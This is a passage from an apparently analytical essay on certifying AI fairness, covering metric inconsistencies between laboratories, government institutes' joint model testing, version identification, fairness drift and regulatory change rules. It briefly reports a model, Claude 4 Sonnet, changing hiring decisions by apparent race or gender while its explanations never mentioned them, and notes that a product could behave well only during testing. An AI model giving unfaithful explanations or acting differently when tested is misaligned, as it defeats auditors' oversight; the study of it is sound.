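| Model | Bias Index from ideal values | Bias Index from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "Fair" baseline | 0.38 | 0 |
| Race-bias model | 0.18 | 0.20 |

One laboratory would conclude that the race-bias model is the fairer of the two, and the other would conclude the opposite. Each could cite a different published formula for the same Indian score, and Avinash Agarwal is an author of both papers that give the formulas.

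Two laboratories could also get very different scores from identical predictions if they coded the favourable outcome differently. The COMPAS data use 1 for a defendant who reoffended and 0 for one who did not, while the paper's formulas treat a prediction of 1 as the favourable outcome. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of one group and 20% of another will reoffend. If reoffending counts as favourable, the disparate impact is 2.0, which is 1.0 away from the ideal. If not reoffending counts as favourable, the rates are 60% and 80%, so the disparate impact is 0.75, which is 0.25 away from the ideal.

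These are early, fixable problems in a research tool. But laboratories that share software will agree even when it is wrong. If ten laboratories had run this code, they might all have reported the same equalized odds figure, at half the correct value.

### What happened when governments tested the same model

The nearest thing to a proficiency test for AI comes from a network of government institutes, which UK AISI (2026), the British member, lists as covering nine countries and the European Union. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group was then called, reported the results on a set of school mathematics problems and a reading-comprehension test:

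| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The institutes had agreed to give the model eight worked examples before each mathematics problem, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their results still differed by more than five points. They exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found that the difference arose because their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed the model different lengths of working. The test had been marking some correct answers wrong, and after the correction Singapore's figure rose from 89.9 to 96.2.

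On the reading test, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions to see how much that mattered. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. The Eₙ formula gives about 9, where anything above 1 is a problem, even if the ± figures are single standard errors and need doubling for a 95% range. The institutes' stated uncertainty covered the sampling of questions but left out the choice of instructions, which contributed far more.

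Later exercises included less independent testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the network's three published exercises, the last from July 2025. The lead institutes ran the models in all three. Some other members also ran tests, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada doing so. In a proficiency test, each laboratory must make the whole measurement itself, whereas these exercises mostly compared how people and software judged the same outputs.

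*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which two models answered risky requests in ten languages. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human annotators then judged the same answers. The automated judge and the annotators disagreed fairly often, on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the answer began with a warning but then gave harmful details, and the automated judge accepted it because of the warning.

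The human judgments varied too. Some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In one case the French and English answers had similar content, but only the French annotator found the instructions detailed enough to act on. The annotators could also see which model had written an answer and what the automated judge had decided, so the true disagreement may be larger than the published rates. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that some subjectivity remained despite detailed guides and long discussion of the criteria.

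Some test questions had different right answers in different places. The Canadian team found that a Cantonese prompt designed to test for copyright violation did not work in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright since 2016.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that in some existing tests a language model simulated the tools, so an agent could get a different response each time. The testers replaced those simulations with fixed code and used two automated judges instead of one. According to Adan and colleagues, automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The results for Telugu and Hindi are discouraging for any plan to certify language models in India.

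None of these exercises measured group fairness, and a loan model is much simpler to test. Its output is a yes or a no, the records show who repaid, and nobody has to judge whether an answer was acceptable. The Indian standard's restriction to tabular data therefore helps laboratories agree. If TEC extended it to language models, as Agarwal, Kumar and Nene propose, the laboratories would face the problems the institutes found.

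### How much better methods could repair

The 2024 pilot is also the best evidence that laboratories can get their results to agree. A gap of more than five points nearly disappeared once the teams shared their code and logs. The network has since turned such lessons into guidance. NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document published under the network's new name, has sections on running and debugging an evaluation and tracking its results.

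For fairness tests, TEC could publish the code with reference cases, which are small files of predictions, outcomes and groups for which anyone can work out the metrics by hand. Every laboratory would have to reproduce the known answers before testing a real product. A file with a true-positive gap of 0.226 and a false-positive gap of 0.126 would have quickly revealed the equalized odds error. The reference cases should also specify which outcome is favourable and whether the Bias Index starts from the ideal values.

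If an independent body kept a sealed test set secret from developers, they could not pick a lucky split of the data or train on the test records, and every laboratory would count the same people. The laboratories would then agree, but their shared result could still be inaccurate. If the set contained only 46 women, they would all report the same gap, which could be 15 points away from the true one.

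So the set has to be large, and how large depends on the decision rule. Under the strict rule used for routers, a model passes only if its measured gap plus the uncertainty stays within the limit. With a limit of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.15, even a model with a measured gap of zero would fail. Cutting the uncertainty to 0.05 requires nine times as many people. With German Credit's mix of men and women, that is about 1,350 people, more than the whole dataset contains. Cutting it to 0.02 requires about 8,400.

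Small groups require larger random samples. If a community makes up 2% of applicants and 65% of its members are good risks, a laboratory sampling at random would need about 21,000 records to find 270 good risks in that community. It can avoid collecting most of these records by deliberately oversampling the community. This does not distort the equal opportunity difference, which compares rates within groups, but it would distort overall figures such as the system's accuracy unless the laboratory corrected for it.

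For the remaining choices, Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests before running them and document every analysis, including those they do not use. A certifier could also use the multiverse method of Simson and colleagues, running all the evaluations that a regulator considers reasonable and reporting the range of results. The case for certifying a model is much stronger if its gap stays below 0.1 under every reasonable grouping than if it passes under only one.

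Sealed sets will work best for products that many customers use with the same inputs. A bank's own loan model takes inputs that only the bank collects, so the test data have to come from the bank. The laboratory should then draw the random sample itself from the full records rather than accept a file the bank has prepared.

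## Whether the system in use is still the one that was tested

Even if every laboratory measured a loan model the same way, the result would describe the system on the laboratory's computers, not the one the bank uses to assess applicants. A router's maker sets its radio power in advance, and a household mostly plugs it in. But a bank that buys a loan model chooses the score an applicant needs, supplies the data in its own format and may retrain the model on its own customers' data.

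TEC would have to decide which parts of an AI system make up a version before it could apply its rule about new software versions.

### What the certificate would cover

A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are the obvious candidate for the "type", because the developer can give every customer an identical copy. But a bank needs more than the weights to approve a loan, including a pipeline, the software that prepares the inputs and passes them to the model. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene report that the Indian fairness standard counts the pipeline as a separate component. The twelve-step procedure that Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2022 doesn't require a certificate to name a model version, a cut-off score or a deployer (the organisation using the system).

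| Part of the system | Who usually controls it | A change that could affect fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Retraining on newer loans |
| Prompt and settings | Developer, host or deployer | New instructions to a language model |
| Cut-off score | Deployer | A stricter lending policy |
| Input pipeline | Deployer | Recording a missing income as zero |
| Applicants | Nobody | A new branch in a poorer district |

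The pipeline that feeds data to the model is easy to overlook. Suppose a bank's software records a blank income field as zero, and women in informal work leave the field blank more often than men. The model will reject more of these women than it did in the laboratory, where every record was complete, even though its weights are the same.

A certificate for the weights alone could cover a thousand banks, but each bank would learn little from it about its own lending. A bank would learn much more from a certificate for its whole installation, but nobody else would learn anything from it. Certifying each installation would work like the website audits that Agarwal and colleagues took as their model, and would lose the savings from testing once for many buyers.

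### One model with four cut-offs

A hypothetical model gives loan applicants a score from 0 to 100. Group A has 500 applicants who would repay and group B has 300. The regulator allows the bank's approval rates for these applicants to differ by up to 0.1 between the groups.

| Cut-off score | Reliable borrowers approved, A | Reliable borrowers approved, B | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 475 (95%) | 279 (93%) | 0.02 | Pass |
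| 60 | 400 (80%) | 216 (72%) | 0.08 | Pass |
| 75 | 250 (50%) | 90 (30%) | 0.20 | Fail |
| 90 | 50 (10%) | 12 (4%) | 0.06 | Pass |

The weights and the applicants are the same in every row. If the laboratory tests the model with a cut-off of 60 and a bank worried about losses then raises the cut-off to 75, the bank is using a certified model that would fail the test.

The model passes again at 90 because it rejects nearly everyone, which leaves little room for a gap between the groups. A reliable borrower in group B is still only 40% as likely to be approved as one in group A. TEC's shortcut of testing only the most powerful radio in a family would not work here either, because the model passes at 60 and at 90 but fails in between.

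This problem takes little work to solve, because the laboratory can calculate the gap at every cut-off from a single set of scores. The certificate could then list the cut-offs at which the model passed.

### When the test leaves out details of the job

Language models add another difficulty because every employer writes its own instructions, which are part of the model's input. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether a hiring model that looks fair in a simple test stays fair when the instructions resemble a real job search.

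Researchers gave seven models pairs of applications that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the applicant's name, and asked whether to interview each person. The material included 111 real résumés from information technology. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, and the main figures are averages across those instructions. In the simple test, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero, and below 2 percentage points for the four models with public weights.

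Karvonen and Marks then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and white candidates for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. If the limit were 10 points, Mistral's model would pass the simple test and fail the realistic one, while the commercial models would pass both.

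The gaps favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused them, but removing it made little difference. For the commercial models, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer eliminated the gap, and telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer could easily add that instruction, which is a cut-off score expressed in words, after buying a certified product.

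In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. An assessor therefore has to compare a model's decisions and can't rely on the reasons it gives for them.

Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures do not describe current products. The realistic test was also fairly simple and left out detailed job descriptions and the later stages of hiring. But the results show that a small gap under one prompt can be poor evidence about the gap under another, which matters if TEC extends its standard from tables to language models.

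Karvonen and Marks also found a method that worked much more reliably than instructions. They located the patterns that correspond to race and gender inside the four public models, and neutralised them while the models ran. The gaps then stayed below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, and usually below 1. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. If this works on newer models, a certificate for a modified model could cover many employers' prompts, though the laboratory would still need to test a good range of them.

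A developer can also build a product that behaves well only during testing. Certifiers of physical goods face the same risk.

### Checking which version is running

AI systems are easier to identify than routers in one respect. Software can calculate a short code called a cryptographic hash, 64 characters long in one common method, from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, and a secure method makes it impractical to construct another file with the same code. The laboratory could print the hash on the certificate, and a bank could check its own copy without special equipment. TEC's inspectors have to compare a router's circuit boards with a bill of materials, and two genuine routers still differ slightly. Some researchers already identify models by hash, as in *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on forecasting the condition of intensive-care patients.

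A hash covers only the files used to calculate it. The developer could include the files that contain the prompt, the cut-off and the pipeline's code, so that changing any of these would also change the hash. But calculating the hash requires having the files, and many customers never receive them. Their software sends requests over the internet, through an API, to a model on another company's computers, and they see only the model's name and its answers.

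In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether companies were serving the models they named. They chose four of Meta's Llama language models because Meta publishes the weights, so anyone can run a reference copy. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 versions of these models from nine companies. They had the reference copy and each company's version continue the same 25 Wikipedia passages, ten times each, and compared the texts character by character. For the smaller models they added programming tasks and general instructions. If two sets of texts differ from each other more than the texts within each set do, they probably came from different models.

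The test flagged 11 of the 31 versions. One of Perplexity's versions was about as far from Meta's original as the original was from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The companies may have had ordinary reasons for the changes, such as rounding the weights to reduce computing costs, but only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the output. All of Together AI's versions passed, and the paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company.

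The other 20 may still have differed from Meta's originals. In simulations with known alterations, the test typically caught a change 77% of the time, and the researchers used a more cautious rule for the real companies. Different text also need not mean less fair decisions, since rounding the weights might change the wording of a model's answers without changing whom it recommends for an interview. Gao and colleagues did not measure fairness.

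In another experiment, a Llama model was trained further on programming examples. After a single pass through those examples, the test could usually detect a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia passages. An update for one purpose can therefore change a model's behaviour on other tasks, so a developer's assurance that an update had nothing to do with hiring is weak evidence that the hiring decisions stayed the same.

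Those companies may serve their models differently now. Researchers have since turned to resellers, which can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed detectably from the official models' answers. According to the paper, passing such a test does not certify a reseller, since the test covers only the questions asked.

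Detection has also improved. *KBF* (2026) tests models with questions at the edge of their knowledge, where they tend to repeat characteristic wrong answers. In a trial covering 16 commercial services, this method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons with the genuine model. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

The tests can also mistake an honest company's choices for fraud when an auditor compares its service with just one reference configuration. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists some of these choices, including the standing instructions a company gives the model and the "temperature", which sets how random its answers are. Companies usually don't document them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) and *CertClaim* (2026) raise the same problem.

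These researchers want a test that ignores legitimate changes to the settings, which makes sense for a customer checking that it got the model it paid for. A fairness certifier can't ignore those changes. Mistral's gap grew by nine points while its weights stayed the same, so a test of the model's identity would have missed the increase. The type has to include at least the instructions and settings when certifying fairness, even if the weights are enough for billing.

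### Training the same model twice

A developer might propose that the certificate cover the training data and code instead. Retraining would then produce another unit of the same type, much as a factory produces another router. This works only if the same data and code reliably produce equally fair systems.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested this with small neural networks in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. In their main experiment, a network used American census data to predict who had a high income. The training had two random elements, the network's starting weights and the order in which it saw the records. They trained 50 networks with both varying, 50 with only the starting weights varying and 50 with only the order varying. They measured fairness as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates between men and women.

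The networks' overall performance was fairly similar from run to run, but their fairness varied much more, and nearly all of this variation came from the order of the training records. During the later stages of training, the fairness of networks trained on the records in the same order rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94, even though they had started from different weights. The correlation was only 0.04 for networks that started from the same weights but were trained on the records in different orders. Two other datasets gave similar results.

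Predictions were least stable for small groups. High-earning women were scarce in the census data, and their predictions were almost twice as likely as any other group's to change at least once late in training. The last records used in training also strongly influenced the network. By reordering the data for one final pass, Ganesh and colleagues could narrow or widen the gap between men and women with little effect on overall accuracy, so an auditor who checked only the training data and the accuracy would not notice the change.

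Suppose a developer retrains a model every month on the same data, and the gap averages 0.07 over many retrainings, with a standard deviation of 0.03 and a bell-shaped distribution. About one version in six will exceed a limit of 0.1. Over twelve months, the chance that at least one version exceeds it is 87%. This can happen even if the certificate was correct for the version the laboratory tested and the developer followed the recipe exactly each time.

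These were simple networks from 2023, and the size of the effect in a current commercial product could be quite different. Black and colleagues' experiments a year later also found large swings between retrained models, including simpler types, but they changed the training and test records each time. Ganesh and colleagues found that a developer who fixes the order of the training records can get nearly the same fairness again. They also found that the spread across successive passes of a single training run closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs, so a laboratory could estimate the variation from saved copies of one model instead of retraining it dozens of times.

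### When the model stays the same and the people change

A model can also become less fair without anyone changing it. Suppose half of the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, would repay a loan. A bank's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Then a large employer of people in group B closes, and the share of applicants in that group who would repay falls to 30%.

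| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Reliable borrowers approved | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| All applicants approved | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 80% | 80% | 63% |

The ratio of approval rates has fallen from 1 to 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. But reliable borrowers in both groups still have the same chance of approval, so a certificate based on equal approval rates for reliable borrowers would still be correct. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that when only the groups' base rates change, some fairness metrics stay fixed and others can drift. The regulator's choice of metric therefore affects how long a certificate stays accurate.

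The proof assumes that the model receives the same kind of data about reliable borrowers as before. But a factory closure would leave many of them with a gap in their employment history, and the model might start rejecting them, which would lower their approval rate too.

Researchers call such changes fairness drift. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defined the term in 2022 as a change in a model's performance that differs between groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the records of 1.74 million operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then left the models unchanged and checked them every quarter until 2023.

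Over those years, women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. The gap in accuracy between women and men grew for all three models. The gap between Black and white patients grew for the pneumonia model, whose accuracy fell for both groups but faster for Black patients.

Other gaps were stable or shrank. The readmission model became less accurate by similar amounts for Black and white patients. The pneumonia model's risk estimates became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, which narrowed the gap. A certifier who looked only at that gap would record an improvement, although the estimates had not improved for either group.

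Davis and colleagues also ran versions of the models that they adjusted whenever the risk estimates became less reliable overall. The adjustments returned the readmission model's gap between women and men to near its original size, reduced the growth of the mortality model's gap and did not change the pneumonia model's gap. Each adjustment aimed to improve predictions for patients as a whole, about nine in ten of whom were men. The researchers describe the work as exploratory, and the quarterly figures for women are uncertain because relatively few patients were women. The mortality model would probably have fallen outside a 10% band from the start, because in 2013 its accuracy was already 12.5 points higher for women than for men.

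Some changes happen much faster. Davis and colleagues cite a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. The hospital using the model temporarily switched it off.

In lending, the evidence on the size of the problem is more reassuring. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tested credit models on successive years of data, partly under a simulated recession. The difference between racial groups stayed between about 0.01 and 0.03 for favourable predictions, and between about 0.01 and 0.08 for true positive rates. Both were within a limit of 0.1, though a model that started close to the limit could have crossed it. True positive rates moved more than the overall rates of favourable predictions, even though they are supposed to stay fixed when only base rates change. Perhaps the recession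 also changed what reliable borrowers looked like, or the true positive rates were noisier because they came from fewer people.

### Fairness in a moving market

A property tax system shows how much fairness can change while every output stays the same. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studies Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county taxes homeowners based on its estimate of each home's value. It revises the estimates every three years, one area at a time, so they stay fixed between revisions while prices change. The system is unfair if it values cheap homes at a larger share of their market price than expensive ones, because owners of cheap homes then pay a higher tax rate.

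Liu measures this with the slope of the logarithm of a home's ratio (its estimated value divided by its price) against the logarithm of its price. A slope of zero is fair. In the southern suburbs the slope was −0.46 in 2017, so a home worth twice as much as another had a ratio about 27% lower. By the end of that three-year cycle, the slope was −0.38 and the difference about 23%. The county had not changed any estimates, but prices had risen faster in cheap neighbourhoods, which brought the ratios there closer to those elsewhere.

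The county then introduced a new machine-learning system, starting in 2021 with Chicago, where it removed about half of the unfairness. In the southern suburbs in 2023, the same system had no detectable effect, with an estimated change in the slope of −0.01 and a standard error of 0.03. Part of the unfairness there had already disappeared. Prices had also just stopped rising in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, so the new estimates for those neighbourhoods were too high from the day they took effect. Someone who audited only the Chicago launch would have rated the system much more highly than someone who audited only the southern one.

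Liu's study concerns tax estimates that stay in force for three years, unlike a credit model that scores each new applicant. But an insurer or lender that fixes a price for the length of a contract has a similar problem. Laboratory tests on old records would not reveal it, because the unfairness comes from what happens to prices afterwards.

A model can perform almost as well years later without being updated. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* followed a model that predicts severe tooth loss, using American surveys with about 2.2 million responses in total. The researchers trained the model on the 2016 survey and left it unchanged. When they compared people with severe tooth loss to people without it, the model gave the person with tooth loss the higher risk 86.4% of the time in 2016 and 85.0% in 2024. These figures describe performance across the whole population,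 and *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing medical models, warns that fairness can get worse even while overall performance appears stable. It also notes that most audits examine a model at a single point in time, so there is less evidence about whether fairness later improves or worsens.

### Frozen, retrained and continuously learning systems

How much of this matters for a given product depends largely on how its developer updates it:

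| | Frozen model | Scheduled retraining | Continuous learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the weights change | Never | At each release | As new data arrive |
| Whether a hash identifies the tested model | Yes | Yes, one for each release | Only for a moment |
| Whether the deployer can change the settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the applicants can change | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A frozen model that the deployer runs itself is closest to a router. The bank can confirm that it has the right file, and if the certificate also specifies the prompt, cut-off and pipeline, the bank can check those too. The applicants can still change, however, and this has no real equivalent in a router test because a router's radiated power does not depend on who uses it.

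Scheduled retraining lets the developer respond to such changes, but each release is a new model whose fairness may differ by chance. Fresh data can also mislead, as the Cook County case shows, if the market turns just after the developer collects them. Still, each release stays unchanged long enough for a laboratory to test it. Testing yearly releases raises a question of cost, whereas a laboratory might never catch up with weekly ones.

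Type approval is least suited to systems that keep learning while in use. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such a system can become biased even when people use it as intended, if one group uses it more than others. A loan model that starts to reject more applicants from group B will also receive fewer of the repayment records that could correct its mistake. Ganesh and colleagues found that the last records in training have a strong influence on a network. They did not study continuous learning, but their finding suggests that a network that keeps learning could closely reflect the data from its most recent customers.

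TEC's faster route normally takes three weeks. A loan model that updates itself every night would change about 21 times in that period, so by the time the certificate arrived, the bank would have stopped using the version it described.

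## How a certificate is kept valid when the product changes

Radio makers faced a similar problem 25 years ago, when software began to change products that the regulator had already approved. In response, the American regulator sorted changes by their effect on the laboratory's measurements.

### Three classes of change to a radio

Under the older American rules, a maker that changed an approved transmitter's frequency, power or type of emission had to apply for a new approval and wait for it before selling the changed version (*Software Defined Radios*, Federal Register, 2001). That was manageable when such changes meant new circuits, but in a software-defined radio, code controls these properties, so a download can change them quickly. The Federal Communications Commission proposed a faster route to approval in January 2001, and the rule followed in October. The proposal was partly meant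 to spare makers from relabeling equipment whenever they loaded new software (Federal Register, 2001).

The current version appears in eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. It describes three classes of "permissive change", which leave the existing certificate in force:

| Class | Effect of the change | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
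| I | No reported characteristic gets worse | Nothing |
| II | Performance gets worse but stays within the limits | File test results for the affected characteristics and wait for acknowledgement before selling |
| III | New software takes a software-defined radio outside its approved frequencies, power or modulation (how it encodes its signal) | File a description and test results with the new software loaded, and wait before loading it |

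The system does not cover software changes that leave radio emissions unaffected, and anyone may make them. A hardware change that alters the maximum power still needs a new certificate.

Whether a change needs a filing depends on how it affects the radio's reported characteristics, not on how much of the product changes. A complete redesign of a router's menus needs no filing, but one altered line of code does if it raises the power above the approved maximum. Under the rule, each version is compared with the characteristics the maker reported for the original certificate, so a maker can't make a radio slightly worse ten times and call each change trivial because it differs little from the previous version.

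### India leaves software updates to the maker

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) does not normally require a change to the certificate for a patch, bug fix or upgrade unless the equipment no longer meets the Essential Requirements. The maker is responsible for finding out whether it still meets them. In practice, this procedure is looser than TEC's rule that a new software version counts as a different model, which on its own would require a new certificate for every security patch.

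The certificate names the software version the maker declared at the time of testing. Under the *Terms and Conditions* (2024) of the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the holder must ensure that later versions still conform. The Department of Telecommunications' *Mandatory Testing and Certification of Telecommunication Equipment* adds that the holder may send TEC a declaration naming the old and new versions and stating that the change does not affect conformance. TEC then acknowledges the declaration.

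TEC examines hardware changes more closely. A new network card requires new tests of only the characteristics it affects, while a new colour or an additional factory requires only paperwork. The modified certificate keeps its number and original expiry date, so a buyer cannot tell from the label which version TEC last reviewed. If the maker does not obtain a required modification to the certificate, TEC treats the product as uncertified.

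An American maker whose update increases stray emissions but keeps them within the limit has to file test results, while an Indian maker does not. The Indian rule costs less and relies more on the maker's honesty, though TEC can test equipment at any time. After ten years, TEC can renew a certificate for another ten if neither the requirements nor the model has changed. It may ask for a new test but doesn't have to, so an unaltered router could stay on sale for twenty years after one test.

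TEC generally leaves old certificates alone when requirements change, but it makes an exception for security. If the government introduces security requirements for a product that has not undergone security testing, they become part of the product's Essential Requirements, and the certificate holder may have to get the product tested. A fairness regulator could apply the same rule when it tightens a limit or adds a protected attribute.

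### Sorting changes to a loan model

In theory, the American classes apply quite well to fairness certificates. Suppose a laboratory certified a loan model with a gap of 0.04 between two groups' true positive rates, against a limit of 0.1. An update that reduces the gap to 0.03 would be Class I, and one that raises it to 0.07 would be Class II. Moving the cut-off score outside the range on the certificate would resemble Class III.

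The developer has to know the effect of an update before it can choose the class. A radio engineer can be confident that new wording in a menu won't change the transmitter's power, but a developer who retrains a model can't be as confident that the gap will stay the same, since Ganesh and colleagues found that merely changing the order of the training records could alter it. Retraining would therefore always need a measurement, and Class I would cover only changes that don't affect decisions, such as the layout of the bank's application page.

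Measurement error also makes the first two classes hard to tell apart. If the laboratory's figures are uncertain by 0.05 either way, it can't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.04 from one of 0.07. Comparing each release only with the previous one would be worse, because three successive increases of 0.03 could each be mistaken for measurement error and together take the model past the limit. The American practice of comparing each release with the original figures is worth copying.

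### Changes agreed in advance

The European Union's AI Act has a similar idea, which it calls "substantial modification". This is a change after the system goes on sale that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the system stays with its current user.

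The same paragraph makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. A nightly update could therefore fall under the original assessment. The article gives no numerical limit on how far performance may move, so the effect of the exception depends heavily on how precisely the developer has to describe the changes. A description such as "The model will learn from new repayments" would permit almost anything, while a statement that the gap will stay below 0.08 at every cut-off between 55 and 65 could be checked.

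A bank can also take on the developer's duties. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for compliance. A bank that retrains a purchased loan model on its own customers' data would have to consider whether this counts as a substantial modification.

None of this yet binds the developer of a hiring or lending system. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they postpone the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. These obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.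 The articles on reassessment and certificates are in section 5, outside the postponed sections, but the developer's duty to have a system assessed is in section 3, so no first assessment is compulsory until December 2027.

American medical regulation has gone further with advance approval. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. A developer that follows the plan can then release the changes it covers without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

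- **A description of the modifications** that the developer intends to make.
- **A modification protocol**, which covers how the developer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update. It includes the performance a new version must reach.
- **An impact assessment** of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart. In February 2020, before the 2022 law, the FDA authorised it with a plan for later modifications.

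A plan for the loan model might allow monthly retraining on the most recent two years of loans, with the same inputs and the same range of cut-offs. Each new version would have to pass a fairness test on a sealed set of records, and the bank would keep the old version if the new one failed. The impact assessment might note that if the model rejects more people from one group, the bank collects fewer repayment records from that group.

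Such a plan has a loophole unless it limits the number of attempts. Suppose a developer's retrained models all have a true gap of 0.13, and each is tested with an uncertainty of 0.05 under the lenient decision rule and a limit of 0.1. Each version has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the developer can retrain five times and test each version on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 47%. The regulator would then be permitting the d-hacking that Black and colleagues described. A sound protocol would fix the number of attempts, require the developer to report failures and use a stricter decision rule.

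### Certificates that expire

Certificates can also expire. Article 44 of the AI Act limits them to five years for AI systems covered by existing product laws and four years for the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit. The certifier can extend a certificate after reassessing the system, and must suspend, withdraw or restrict it if the system stops meeting the requirements and the developer does not fix the fault in time.

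The four-year limit usually doesn't affect hiring and lending systems, because the Act lets their developers carry out the assessment themselves, with no outside certificate to expire. The developers must still reassess a system after a substantial modification.

New York City's Local Law 144 uses a much shorter interval. An employer may use an automated tool to help choose candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The year runs from the date of the audit regardless of updates, so an employer could receive a new version the day after the audit and use it for almost a year before the next audit is due.

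The Indian proposal sets no interval for recertification, and Agarwal and colleagues justify recertifying only by the possibility that a system keeps learning in use. By that reasoning, a model that no longer learns would not need recertification, even if its applicants changed. Agarwal and Nene list continuous monitoring as a third mechanism beside self-certification and third-party certification. They say it is meant to keep a system compliant as technology and regulations change, but they do not explain how it would work for fairness.

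The interval between tests determines how long a problem can last. If a gap exceeds the limit at a random moment and stays above it, and the next test is certain to detect it, the problem lasts for half the interval on average. That is six months with annual audits, two years with a four-year certificate and five years with a ten-year certificate like the one TEC issues for a router.

Periodic tests do much worse when the gap varies erratically between versions. In the earlier example of a model retrained monthly, at least one version was likely to exceed the limit during the year, but an annual audit would have only about a one-in-six chance of testing such a version. A four-year certificate would cover 48 versions, of which seven or eight would probably exceed the limit.

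### How many people it takes to notice

Shorter intervals help only if each test has enough people in it. For a difference between two rates, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the typical rate and d is the difference the test should detect. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a difference of d, called the test's power, at 80%. For a 5-point difference between rates near 50%, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group.

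The last column below assumes that 100 usable cases from each group arrive every month:

| Difference to detect | People per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 4 months |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 16 months |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 8 years |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 33 years |

Halving the difference that a test must detect quadruples the number of people it needs. A large lender could collect 1,570 cases in a few days, but an employer with 20 applicants a month from a small community would need six and a half years, by which time a four-year certificate would have expired. The developer could combine records from many employers, but the combined results might look fair even if those from one employer's installation did not.

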